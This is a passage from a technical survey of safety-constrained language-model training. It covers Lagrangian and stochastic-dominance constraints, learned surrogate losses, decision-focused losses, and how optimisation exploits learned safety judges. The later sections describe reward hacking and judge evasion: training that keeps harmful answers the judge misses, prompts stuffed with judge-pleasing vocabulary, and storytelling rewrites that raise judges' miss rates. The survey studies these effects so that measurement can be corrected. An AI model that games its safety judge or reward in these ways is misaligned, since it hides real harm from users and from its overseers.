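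Other methods leave the model's parameters unchanged and intervene when it answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of prompts to find the multiplier $\lambda$ at which the policy proportional to $\pi_{\rm ref}\,e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$ just meets a limit on average cost. The system, LARA, then samples $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$. This only approximates the calibrated policy. With two equally likely answers, the best of eight samples is the higher-scoring answer 99.6% of the time, however small the difference in score. In the experiments, the calibrated $\lambda$ met the limit on average cost and smaller values did not. LARA can instead guide the choice of each token, but the paper calls that version a heuristic without an exact guarantee.

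*MultiRisk* (2025) compares several scores with thresholds and replaces an answer with a refusal where necessary, to keep each expected loss within its own limit. If one of the losses is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, its limit is also a limit on the harm rate.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its method, RAD, requires *first-order stochastic dominance* over a reference policy, meaning that for every level $u$, costs above $u$ must be no more common than under the reference. At $u=0$, this keeps the harm rate from exceeding the reference's. This limit would be of little use if the reference were a model like Llama before safety training, which gave harmful answers 58% of the time. RAD trains with a smoothed surrogate for dominance, so the limit is guaranteed only if the trained policy satisfies the exact condition.

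The table applies each type of constraint to the policy with costs of $-3$ and $+2$. The harm rates use the cost model's or judge's definition of harm, and the guarantees assume that the policy meets the constraint exactly.

| Constraint | Does the policy pass? | Guaranteed harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 (Safe RLHF, C-DPO, Du and colleagues, LARA) | yes | none |
| Upper confidence bound on average cost at most 0 (HC-RLHF) | yes, with 1,000 test prompts | none |
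| Average score between 0 and 1 at most $d$ (CS-RLHF) | only if $d\ge0.46$, using $\sigma(c)$ as the score | at most $2d$ |
| Cost distribution no worse than the reference's (RAD) | depends on the reference | at most the reference's |
| Worst 10% of costs average at most 0 (CVaR) | no | at most 10% |
| Every cost at most 0 (the target of RePO) | no | 0% |
| Average of the harm indicator at most 10% | no | at most 10% |

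## Can a network learn to stand in for the metric?

Every surrogate so far has a formula that someone derived by hand. Deriving one is difficult for some metrics, such as the output of a program that the developer can run but not inspect. The developer can instead train a neural network to predict the metric's value, then train the model to minimise that prediction, which has a gradient. The network is called a *learned surrogate*, and a safety judge is a familiar example. Most of these methods come from computer vision, so applying them to harm rates is an inference, but the guarantees hold for any metric.

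### When minimising the stand-in is enough

Let $M(f)$ be the harm rate of a candidate model $f$ and $\hat M(f)$ the stand-in's estimate of it. Suppose the estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth for every candidate. If $\hat f$ minimises $\hat M$ and $f^*$ minimises $M$, then

$$M(\hat f)\le \hat M(\hat f)+\epsilon\le \hat M(f^*)+\epsilon\le M(f^*)+2\epsilon.$$

The outer steps use the error bound, and the middle one holds because no candidate has a lower $\hat M$ than $\hat f$. A stand-in that is always within 1 percentage point of the true harm rate therefore leads to a harm rate at most 2 points above the best. The factor of 2 is necessary, because if two models have harm rates of 10% and 12% and the stand-in gives 11% for both, a developer may pick the worse one. If training stops with $\hat M$ still $\delta$ above its minimum, the bound becomes $2\epsilon+\delta$.

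The estimates need not be accurate if they rank the candidates correctly. Suppose that $\hat M(f)<\hat M(g)$ whenever $M(f)<M(g)$. If some candidate had a lower harm rate than $\hat f$, it would also have a lower $\hat M$, which is impossible because $\hat f$ minimizes $\hat M$. So $\hat f$ has the lowest harm rate, even if every estimate is far too high.

However, even if a stand-in orders models exactly as the metric does, a model close to the stand-in's minimum may not do well on the metric. For example, $\hat M=M^{10}$ orders all models correctly but gives a model with a 50% harm rate a value below 0.001. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) study this problem for pairs of ordinary metrics in *Beyond Surrogates*. They ask how far a model can be from the optimum on one metric when it is within a given distance of the optimum on the other, and point out that the answer can be unfavourable even when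 both metrics have the same optimal rules.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers can measure a stand-in's average error on test cases, but the proof above needs a bound on the largest error. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate models, and the stand-in is exact on 999 of them, all with harm rates above zero. The remaining model has a harm rate of 60%, but the stand-in gives it a value of zero. The average error is only $0.6/1000=0.0006$, yet minimising the stand-in always selects this model, because the underestimate gives it the lowest value. A random choice would select it on average once in 1,000 draws.

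With $N$ candidates and an average error of $\delta$, the errors on $\hat f$ and $f^*$ add up to at most $N\delta$, so $\hat f$ is at most $N\delta$ worse than the best candidate. With 1,000 candidates, guaranteeing that $\hat f$ is within 1 percentage point of the best requires an average error of at most 0.00001. A neural network has a continuum of parameter settings, so a small average error doesn't limit how much worse than the best $\hat f$ can be.

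A high rank correlation has the same weakness. Spearman's coefficient, the correlation between two lists of ranks, equals 1 if the orders match exactly. If the model with the 60% harm rate is the worst of the 1,000, the stand-in ranks it first instead of last and shifts every other model by one place, but the coefficient is still $1-6/1001\approx0.994$.

### Networks that predict the metric's value

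Grabocka, Scholz and Schmidt-Thieme proposed an early method in *Learning Surrogate Losses* (2019). As Jiang, Adigun and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Adaptive Surrogates*, one network turns each prediction into a vector, and another estimates the metric from the average of these vectors over all examples. This lets the method handle metrics such as $F_1$ that are not averages of per-example losses. If each vector recorded whether a prompt led to a justified refusal, a needless refusal or a missed harm, the average would contain $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$, and the second network could compute $F_1$ from them.

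Training alternates between the surrogate and the model. The developer runs the current model on some examples, computes the true metric and adjusts the surrogate to reduce its squared error. The developer then holds the surrogate fixed and trains the model to lower the surrogate's output. Both steps are repeated because the model's predictions have changed and the surrogate may be inaccurate on the new ones. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Relational Surrogate Loss Learning*, note that work using this approach dealt mainly with simple binary classification.

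Patel, Hodaň and Matas (2020), in *Learning Surrogates via Deep Embedding*, applied the idea to harder tasks. Their network $h$ maps both the prediction $z$ and the correct answer $y$ to vectors, and the distance between the vectors estimates the metric:

$$\hat e(z,y)=\lVert h(z)-h(y)\rVert_2.$$

A perfect prediction has an estimate of exactly zero, whatever $h$ is. If $e(z,y)$ is the true value, $h$ minimises

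$$\big(\hat e(z,y)-e(z,y)\big)^2+\lambda\big(\lVert\nabla_z\hat e(z,y)\rVert_2-1\big)^2.$$

The second term keeps the length of the gradient near 1, which makes training more stable but does not ensure that the gradient points in a useful direction.

One of their metrics was the edit distance, the number of characters one must add, delete or replace to turn one word into another. They started with a model already trained with cross-entropy to read words in photographs. In each epoch they updated $h$ on a mixture of the model's predictions and randomly corrupted words, then held $h$ fixed and updated the model. After 20,000 iterations, the total edit distance on seven test datasets fell by 10–40% for one model and by 2–21% for a stronger one. The stronger model's accuracy on whole words fell slightly on two of the seven datasets.

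### Accurate values with poor gradients

Patel and colleagues also tuned a detector that draws rotated boxes around text. The metric was intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. They varied the data used to fit the surrogate and trained the detector for 20,000 more iterations each time.

| Data for fitting the surrogate | Surrogate's error | Detector's $F_1$ after tuning |
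|---|---|---|
| Randomly distorted boxes | about ten times higher | 74.81% |
| The detector's own boxes | low | 77.98% |
| Both | low | 80.66% |

The detector's $F_1$ was 77.37% before tuning. The last two surrogates were about equally accurate on the detector's boxes, but one raised $F_1$ by 0.6 percentage points and the other by 3.3. For edit distance, a surrogate fitted only to the model's own outputs was also accurate but did not improve the model.

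Patel and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. For example, suppose a model outputs two numbers, the metric depends only on the first, and the second is zero in all the data. A surrogate equal to the metric plus five times the second number fits the data perfectly, but its gradient also pushes the second number down, which doesn't improve the metric. Random examples in which the second number varies would expose the mistake.

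Even a small error for every possible model does not guarantee good gradients. Take a model with one parameter $\theta$, a metric $M=\theta^2$ and the stand-in

$$\hat M(\theta)=\theta^2+0.01\sin(1000\,\theta).$$

The stand-in is within 0.01 of the metric everywhere, so the metric at the stand-in's lowest point is within 0.02 of its own minimum. But near $\theta=0.5$, where the metric's slope is 1, the stand-in's slope varies between about $-9$ and $11$. Gradient descent with small steps would stop at a local minimum near its starting point, where the metric is about 0.25. The $2\epsilon$ bound applies to the stand-in's global minimum, which training may never reach.

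If a metric $M$ counts decisions, an accurate stand-in for it has a weak gradient. $M$ is constant as long as no decision changes, so a stand-in within $\epsilon$ of $M$ can change by at most $2\epsilon$, however far the scores move. The hinge and logistic losses avoid this problem because they are not designed to match the metric's values.

### Networks that learn only the order

Huang and colleagues argue that a loss only has to show which of two models is better, so requiring it to fit the metric's values is unnecessary. When higher metric values are better, their method, ReLoss, trains a network so that its output has a strong negative rank correlation with the metric.

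Each training step uses a set of batches, some with random predictions and labels and others with predictions saved while a model was training with its usual loss. The developer computes the network's output and the true metric for every batch, then adjusts the network to make the Spearman coefficient between the two lists more negative. Ranks change in jumps, so the developer replaces them with a differentiable approximation. The gradient penalty from Patel and colleagues' method keeps the slopes moderate. After training, the network stays fixed and serves as an ordinary loss, usually in addition to cross-entropy. Learning the loss for image classification took half an hour on one graphics processor.

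| Loss for training an image classifier | Rank correlation with accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.7% | 94.32% | 73.61% |
| Network fitted to the metric's values | 91.7% | 94.11% | 73.88% |
| Network fitted to the order | 98.4% | 94.57% | 74.15% |
| Network fitted to the order, without cross-entropy | 98.4% | 93.82% | 73.91% |

Fitting the order worked better than fitting the values, but the gain over cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 is no larger than the standard deviation of cross-entropy over five runs (0.25 points). Without cross-entropy, the learned loss did worse than cross-entropy alone on CIFAR-10 (last row) and on ImageNet (75.9% against 76.5%), despite its higher rank correlation. Huang and colleagues suggest that training gets stuck at points where the learned loss is inaccurate. This is consistent with the example of 1,000 models,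 where a correlation of 0.994 did not prevent the worst choice.

ReLoss helped more where the usual loss correlated poorly with the metric. For locating people's joints in images, squared error had a rank correlation of only 47% with the metric, compared with 86% for ReLoss. Adding ReLoss raised one model's average precision from 70.4 to 71.9, but a stronger model's only from 74.4 to 74.8.

Huang and colleagues write that if the loss is fully correlated with the metric, lowering it will always improve the metric. This is true if both are computed on the whole dataset, but training averages the loss over batches, and a loss that orders individual batches correctly can still order the averages wrongly. Suppose model A has an error rate of 10% on each of two batches, and model B has 0% on one and 18% on the other. B has the lower average, 9% against 10%. The square of the error rate orders batches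 exactly as the error rate does, but its average is 0.010 for A and 0.0162 for B, so minimising it selects A. A stand-in whose values are within $\epsilon$ of the metric on every batch doesn't have this problem, because its average is also within $\epsilon$ of the metric's average.

In *Neural Network Training and Non-Differentiable Objective Functions*, Patel (2023) returned to edit distance and left out training examples where the surrogate was inaccurate. This improved total edit distance by 11.2% on average and outperformed the earlier version. Filtering removes known errors, but the model can still move to predictions on which nobody has checked the surrogate. For recall among the top $k$ search results, which depends on the whole ranked list, Patel went back to a hand-designed surrogate with smooth versions of sorting and counting.

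### Re-estimating the link during training

Jiang and colleagues keep the hand-derived losses and learn only how the metric depends on them. They choose $K$ convex losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K$, such as the average hinge loss on harmful prompts and the average on benign ones, and write the metric as

$$M(\theta)=\psi\big(\ell_1(\theta),\dots,\ell_K(\theta)\big)+s(\theta).$$

The function $\psi$ is unknown but never decreases when one of the losses increases. The slack $s$ is whatever the losses cannot explain.

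At each step, the algorithm perturbs the model's parameters at random many times and records how the losses and the metric change. It then regresses the metric changes on the loss changes to estimate the slopes of $\psi$ near the current model. If the slopes were 0.3 for harmful prompts and 0.1 for benign ones, lowering the harmful loss would improve the metric three times as much as lowering the benign loss by the same amount. The algorithm sets a target for each loss by moving against these slopes. It trains the model toward these targets, penalizing only losses above them, and then estimates the slopes again at the new model.

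The perturbations are large enough to change some decisions, so the method can find a direction even though the metric's gradient is zero. It also needs to estimate only $K$ slopes instead of one for every parameter. Reweighting the losses can fix failures like that of the linear classifier that made 90 errors on 100 prompts. Giving the harmful prompts more than about 2.2 times their normal weight would have reduced the errors to 10.

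The convergence theorem assumes that $\psi$ and the losses are smooth, with bounded slopes, and that the losses themselves are bounded. The training towards the targets must also be accurate enough. If the slope estimates have a mean squared error of at most $\kappa$, then after $T$ steps

$$\min_{t\le T}\mathbb E\,\big\lVert\nabla\psi(\ell(\theta_t))\big\rVert^2\le C\Big(\frac{\beta}{\sqrt T}+\sqrt{\kappa}+\sqrt{L}\,\kappa^{1/4}\Big),$$

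where $\beta$ and $L$ describe how smooth and how steep $\psi$ is, and $C$ depends on the other constants. The first term vanishes with more steps, but the others remain. Even with many perturbations, the proven bound on $\kappa$ for the regression is proportional to the cube root of the largest slack. Ignoring constants, a slack of 0.01 leaves a last term of about $0.01^{1/12}\approx0.68$.

A small gradient means the model is near a stationary point of $\psi(\ell(\theta))$, which may be a poor local minimum. Jiang and colleagues extend the result to the metric itself if the slack does not change abruptly with the parameters. A count on a finite sample breaks this condition because it jumps while $\psi$ and the losses vary smoothly, so the slack must jump too. Their experiments also go beyond the theorem because they use the hinge loss, which has a corner.

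In those experiments, the method roughly matched algorithms designed for a known metric. It was more useful when the training labels were proxies for the true ones and a small validation set had the correct labels. One such task was to decide whether two listings describe the same business, with a shared phone number as the proxy.

| Method | Error on business listings | Error on Adult census data |
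|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on proxy labels | 34.0% | 33.3% |
| The same, with a tuned threshold | 25.1% | 32.2% |
| Adaptive, hinge losses | 25.6% | 31.4% |
| Adaptive, sigmoid losses | 23.6% | 31.4% |

Tuning one threshold achieved most of the improvement on the business listings and beat the adaptive method with hinge losses. Jiang and colleagues recommend it as a required baseline, and it also takes much less compute for a refusal classifier. Their runs used 250 steps with 1,000 perturbations each, and every perturbation compares two models, for a total of 500,000 evaluations of the metric. That is feasible for a linear classifier, but for a chatbot's harm rate, each evaluation would require generating and judging a new set of answers.

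### Losses derived for decisions

A derivation by hand can prove consistency where a learned surrogate offers only the $2\epsilon$ bound. One example comes from problems in which a model predicts a vector of costs $\hat c$ and a solver picks the decision $w^*(\hat c)$ that minimises $\hat c\cdot w$ over a set $W$ of possible decisions. If the true costs are $c$, the regret is

$$c\cdot w^*(\hat c)-c\cdot w^*(c).$$

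Refusal fits this form. Let $w$ be the probability of refusing, between 0 and 1, and let $c$ be the cost of refusing minus the cost of complying, which is $-1$ for a harmful prompt and $1$ for a benign one. The system refuses if $\hat c$ is negative, and the regret is 1 for each error and 0 otherwise.

Regret, like the error count, has zero gradient almost everywhere. Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization*, show that much of this problem remains after smoothing the solver. With a penalty of $\frac\gamma2 w^2$, the refusal probability $w$ becomes $-\hat c/\gamma$, clipped to $[0, 1]$. It varies smoothly between those limits but is zero for any positive $\hat c$, so a model that confidently complies with a harmful prompt still gets no gradient.

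Elmachtoub and Grigas's SPO+ loss (short for "smart predict, then optimise") is a convex upper bound on the regret:

$$\max_{w\in W}\,(c-2\hat c)\cdot w+2\hat c\cdot w^*(c)-c\cdot w^*(c).$$

For refusals, the loss equals $\max(0,1+2\hat c)$ on a harmful prompt and $\max(0,1-2\hat c)$ on a benign one, which is the hinge loss with the score $-2\hat c$.

*Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan, 2026) reports that Elmachtoub and Grigas proved SPO+ is Fisher consistent if the costs have a continuous, symmetric distribution. Symmetry matters because of the form of the loss's gradient, which Mandi and colleagues give as $2\big(w^*(c)-w^*(2\hat c-c)\big)$. If $c$ is symmetric around its mean $\bar c$, then $2\bar c-c$ has the same distribution as $c$. At $\hat c=\bar c$ the two terms therefore have the same average, so the expected gradient is zero and $\bar c$ minimises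 the convex loss. Since the true cost is linear in the decision, the best decision for $\bar c$ is also the best on average.

Rare but severe harm breaks the symmetry. Suppose refusing a prompt costs 1 with probability 0.9, because the request is benign, and saves 20 with probability 0.1. The average cost of refusing is $0.9-2=-1.1$, so refusing is better. The expected SPO+ loss is

$$0.9\max(0,1-2\hat c)+0.1\max(0,20+2\hat c),$$

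which is lowest at $\hat c=0.5$, so the system complies. The severity of the harm moves the corner of the second term but leaves its slope unchanged, so the more frequent label wins. Spreading each cost slightly around its value would make the distribution continuous without changing the decision. The cost-weighted hinge loss gets this case right because it multiplies the slope by 20. Symmetry isn't necessary, though. With costs of $\pm1$, SPO+ is the hinge loss and is consistent for every $\eta$.

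Two papers from 2026 extend SPO+ to solvers that protect against errors in the predicted costs. Caunhye and colleagues claim that their surrogate is Fisher consistent "with high probability" if the predicted costs are centred. Under their definition, a surrogate is either consistent or not for a given distribution, so a probability below 1 does not establish consistency. The surrogate is also not convex in general, although they say it is. Without protection against errors, the surrogate for a harmful prompt is 0 for $\hat c<0$ and $1+\hat c$ for $\hat c\ge0$. It therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at $\hat c=0$, which a convex function cannot do.

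Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, give a more precise condition. Their solver uses the penalty $\frac\gamma2\lVert w\rVert^2$, where a larger $\gamma$ gives more protection, and they derive a convex surrogate for the resulting cost. The surrogate is Fisher consistent if $\gamma$ is below a threshold computable with a linear program. The condition involves $\gamma$ because the predictions that lead to the best decision depend on it, while the surrogate's minimiser is always twice the average cost.

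For refusals, suppose the cost of refusing is symmetric around an average of $-1$, so that always refusing is best. The surrogate's minimiser is $-2$, and the solver refuses with probability $2/\gamma$, or always if $\gamma\le2$. At $\gamma=4$ it refuses only half the time, even with unlimited data, although a prediction of $-4$ would make it always refuse. Tan and colleagues' finite-sample bounds shrink in proportion to $1/\gamma$, so more protection (a larger $\gamma$) reduces the data needed for a given accuracy, but above the threshold no amount of data removes the bias. They also improve the surrogate's solution by gradient descent on the smoothed cost. This would work in the refusal example at $\gamma=4$, because a prediction of $-2$ lies between the cut-offs, where the refusal probability still changes with the prediction.

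## What happens when training exploits a learned safety judge?

A developer who cannot have people read every answer can measure the harm rate with a safety judge, which is a learned surrogate for human verdicts. Suppose the judge flags 5% of harmless answers (its *false-alarm rate*) and fails to flag 20% of harmful ones (its *miss rate*), whichever model wrote them. If a share $h$ of a model's answers is harmful, the measured harm rate is

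$$0.05\,(1-h)+0.80\,h=0.05+0.75\,h.$$

Models with true harm rates of 10% and 6% have measured rates of 12.5% and 9.5%. Both measured rates are too high, but the safer model still has the lower one.

If a judge has false-alarm rate $f$ and miss rate $m$, and the true rate of harmful answers is $h$, the measured rate is $f+(1-m-f)\,h$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this standard formula to language models as judges. The measured rate rises with $h$ whenever the judge flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones ($1-m>f$). Minimising the measured rate then also minimises the true rate, and here a measured rate 1 percentage point above its minimum means a true rate 1.3 points above its own. The $2\epsilon$ bound for learned surrogates would allow a gap of 40 points, because the judge's error $\epsilon$ can be as large as 20 points.

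### Errors that depend on the model

Now add a third model, with a style that makes the judge miss 70% of its harmful answers.

| Model | True harm rate | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Measured harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 20% | 5% | 9.5% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 5% | 12.5% |
| C | 15% | 70% | 5% | 8.75% |

Model C is the most harmful of the three and has the lowest measured rate. Let $u=mh-f(1-h)$ be the amount by which the judge understates a model's harm rate, so that the measured rate is $h-u$. Model A keeps the lowest measured rate exactly when, for every other model,

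$$u-u_A<h-h_A.$$

The judge ranks two models correctly only if it understates the more harmful model's harm by an extra amount smaller than the extra harm. Model C has 9 points more harm than A, but its harm is understated by 9.75 points more, so C scores as safer. It would do so at any miss rate above 65%.

When harm is rare, small differences in a judge's false-alarm rate can change which model appears safer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of items violate a policy and the false-alarm rate is also 0.1%, about half of the flagged items are harmless. If the judge misses 10% of harmful outputs, a model with 0.2% true harm and a 0.05% false-alarm rate has a measured harm rate of 0.23%, while a model with 0.1% true harm and a 0.2% false-alarm rate has a measured harm rate of 0.29%.

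If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same text, its miss rate can vary with the harmful answers a model gives. For a model that gave only harmful answers the judge misses, the miss rate would be 100% and the measured harm rate would be zero. Suppose every prompt has at least one harmless answer that the judge passes. Minimising the measured rate over all models is then Fisher consistent for the harm rate only if the judge misses no harmful answers. False alarms do not break consistency in this case, but they restrict which harmless answers the model can give.

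### Why training raises the miss rate

Even a Kullback–Leibler penalty leaves much of this problem in place. In the earlier example, the reference model had a harm rate of 30% and all answers were equally helpful. With a perfect judge, a multiplier of $\lambda=3.75\beta$ on harm lowered that rate to 1%. If the judge instead misses 20% of the reference model's harmful answers and flags 5% of its harmless ones, the same multiplier divides the weight of every flagged answer by about 43 and leaves the other weights unchanged.

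| Share of answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 24% | 0.8% |
| Harmful and missed | 6% | 8.2% |
| Harmless and flagged | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| Harmless and passed | 66.5% | 90.9% |

The measured harm rate falls from 27.5% to 0.9%, but the true rate falls only to 9.0%, and the miss rate rises from 20% to 91%. The miss rate rises because training removes the harmful answers that the judge flags and keeps the rest, while the judge's verdict on each answer stays the same. No multiplier can bring the true rate below 8.3%. If harmful answers also receive a helpfulness reward $2\beta$ higher than harmless ones, this minimum is 40%.

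Gradient training does this gradually. Suppose a model gives answers of type $k$ with probability $p_k$, computed from logits by a softmax, and the judge passes that type at rate $a_k$. The derivative of the overall pass rate $\bar a$ with respect to the type's logit is $p_k(a_k-\bar a)$. Training therefore raises logits fastest for types that the model already gives fairly often and that the judge passes more often than the average answer.

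Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this on maths problems. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce 14 types of worthless answer at controlled rates, then trained it with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Training exploited one of these types in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first type exploited had the highest product of two rates: how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The acceptance rate alone identified the right type in 6 runs, and the production rate alone in 2. In some runs, a type that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first.

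The fine-tuning was necessary because the original model almost never gave such answers (19 times in 174,760), and three control runs without it showed no exploitation within 300 steps. A judge can therefore have serious flaws that training does not exploit for some time. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where the worthless answer the judge accepted was often the only one in its group to earn a reward. In safety training, the equivalent might be prompts on which the judge flags nearly everything the model writes, though the study did not test this.

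Optimisation can exploit a judge even when the model's parameters stay fixed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimiser that only rewrote prompts filled them with vocabulary the judge scored highly, without improving the content.

### Reward as true utility plus error

A graded score can fail more severely than a yes-or-no verdict because it may have no upper limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward as

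$$U=V+X,$$

where $V$ is the true utility of an answer and $X$ is the error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In safety training, $V$ could be how harmless an answer really is and $X$ the amount by which the judge overrates it.

The result depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every $a>0$. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any chosen reward level and any positive Kullback–Leibler divergence, some policy has a higher average reward and a smaller divergence from the reference model.

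The proof constructs the policy. It gives the answers with rewards above $t$ a total probability of $c/t$, which adds about $c$ or more to the average reward when $t$ is large. The divergence is at most about

$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{1}{P(U>t)},$$

and because the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of $t$, this vanishes as $t$ increases. For example, let $P(U>t)=t^{-3}$, $c=10$ and $t=10{,}000$. The policy changes one answer in 1,000, raises the average reward by at least 10 and has a divergence of only 0.02 nats. With $P(U>t)=e^{-t}$, the same construction would cost 10 nats.

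If the heavy tail comes from the error and true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference has almost the same average utility as the reference, so its enormous reward is almost entirely error. The usual formula for the best policy is also undefined, because the weights $\pi_{\rm ref}\,e^{U/\beta}$ add up to infinity.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which might still increase true utility. They also prove a version without a divergence penalty, in which a developer keeps only answers with rewards above a threshold. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail than utility does, the average utility of the kept answers approaches the average for all answers as the threshold rises.

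### When the error does little damage

For light-tailed errors that are independent of true utility, the conclusion is the opposite. Kwa and colleagues prove that if utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the average utility of the best policy grow without limit. The reason is that the best policy's weight factorises:

$$e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}.$$

Under independence, the second factor does not affect the distribution of $V$, so the policy reaches the same utility as it would with a perfect reward.

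Suppose $V$ and $X$ are normal with mean 0 and variances 1 and 4. The best policy raises the average of $V$ by $1/\beta$ and that of $X$ by $4/\beta$. At $\beta=0.5$ the reward rises by 10, of which 2 is a real improvement in $V$ and 8 comes from $X$. The argument requires tails that fall faster than any exponential, as normal tails do, because otherwise no best policy exists when $\beta$ is small enough.

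Whether the error is independent of the true utility $V$ matters as much as how heavy the error's tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which $V$ is standard normal and the error has mean zero at every level of $V$, with variance 4 when $V$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and no error otherwise. The highest rewards then come from large errors on middling answers. As the reward threshold rises, the average utility of answers above it tends to 1, not to 0 as they state, because an answer with utility near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to pass. With either limit, the average utility stops improving.

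To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. They used each model to score 30,000 random token sequences, and used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, except for Starling's rewards on random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward, so they found nothing like the policy in the theorem.

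These checks suggest light tails, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light tails do not make errors independent of utility. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising small reward models too far lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues attribute this decline to dependence between error and utility.

A yes-or-no verdict cannot be heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues name bounded rewards as one way to prevent the catastrophic case. The milder failure can still occur, as in the example where the true harm rate stayed at 9%. The reassuring theorem does not apply to such a verdict because it assumes that the judge's error is independent of the truth. A yes-or-no judge can err only by passing a harmful answer or flagging a harmless one, so its error always depends on the truth. A cost model with unbounded scores, like the one in Safe RLHF's constraint,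 is more exposed to extreme errors.

### How much do safety judges' errors vary?

Some judges' errors vary a lot with style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, in three neutral styles. Human annotators gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels as the originals, but the verdicts of four safety judges changed, most for the storytelling style.

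| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, storytelling | False alarms, original | False alarms, storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

At the HarmBench judge's error rates, a completely harmless model with the original style would get a measured harm rate of 22%, while a storytelling model with a true harm rate of 10% would get 19%. The more harmful model would appear safer, as with Model C. But each of the judge's rates comes from only 50 answers, so the difference between 22% and 14% is four answers. Rewriting the answers as bullet points changed no judge's miss rate by more than 2 percentage points.

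Other evidence is more mixed. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added text around 600 unchanged replies and found that the verdicts of most of the eight judges it tested barely changed. However, changes of tone alone flipped about 2% of the correct verdicts of the two most sensitive judges. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) found that, for answers in Chinese, the error rates of seven safety judges depended jointly on the category of harm and on how the text had been transformed.

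*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels for answers that four open-weight models gave under attack. The judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the answer and was often near chance. People labelled only answers that another judge had flagged, so the sample contains many false alarms and is of little use for measuring harm that the flagging judge missed. The paper also found that attacks which sample many answers and keep the one with the highest harm score tend to select false alarms. Training that selects for low harm scores should similarly favour harmful answers that the judge misses.

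The choice of judge can also change the size of a reported improvement. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) used two judges to score the same answers from clinical language models. The prompting method reduced the rate of unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge and by 13.1 according to the other. The judges' unsafe rates differed by 54 points for one model and about 5 for another. If each judge had the same error rates on every model, this could happen only if the models' true unsafe rates were very far apart. Without human labels, it is unclear which judge was more accurate. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) also found that twelve wordings of the judge's prompt gave harm rates between 13.3% and 37.5% for the same model, and that the range differed from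 model to model.

None of these studies tracked a safety judge's miss rate against human labels while a model trained against that judge. The closest is *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which covers general answer quality rather than safety. Models trained against a small judge scored increasingly well with that judge, but their scores from a much larger judge not used in training eventually fell. The fall was steep when the small judge gave its verdict directly and milder when it reasoned first. Because the larger judge is also a model, this is more direct evidence of growing disagreement between judges than of growing error.

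Peng and colleagues' results for Alpaca-7B contain a similar hint. The cost model rated Safe RLHF's answers harmful less often than SACPO's, but GPT-4 ranked the two methods in the opposite order. The two evaluations used different sets of prompts, which could also explain the reversal.

### Correcting measured rates with human labels

If human labels reveal the judge's error rates, a developer can solve the formula for the measured rate $r$ to recover the true one:

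$$h=\frac{r-f}{1-m-f}.$$

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator* of 1978. It requires a judge that flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. For Model B it gives $(0.125-0.05)/0.75=10\%$, which is correct.

Correcting one model's results with another model's error rates can make the correction useless. With the error rates for A and B, Model C's estimate is 5%, still below A's 6%. Using the same $f$ and $m$ for every model never changes their order, because the estimate increases with $r$. With Model C's own miss rate of 70%, its estimate is 15%, which is correct.

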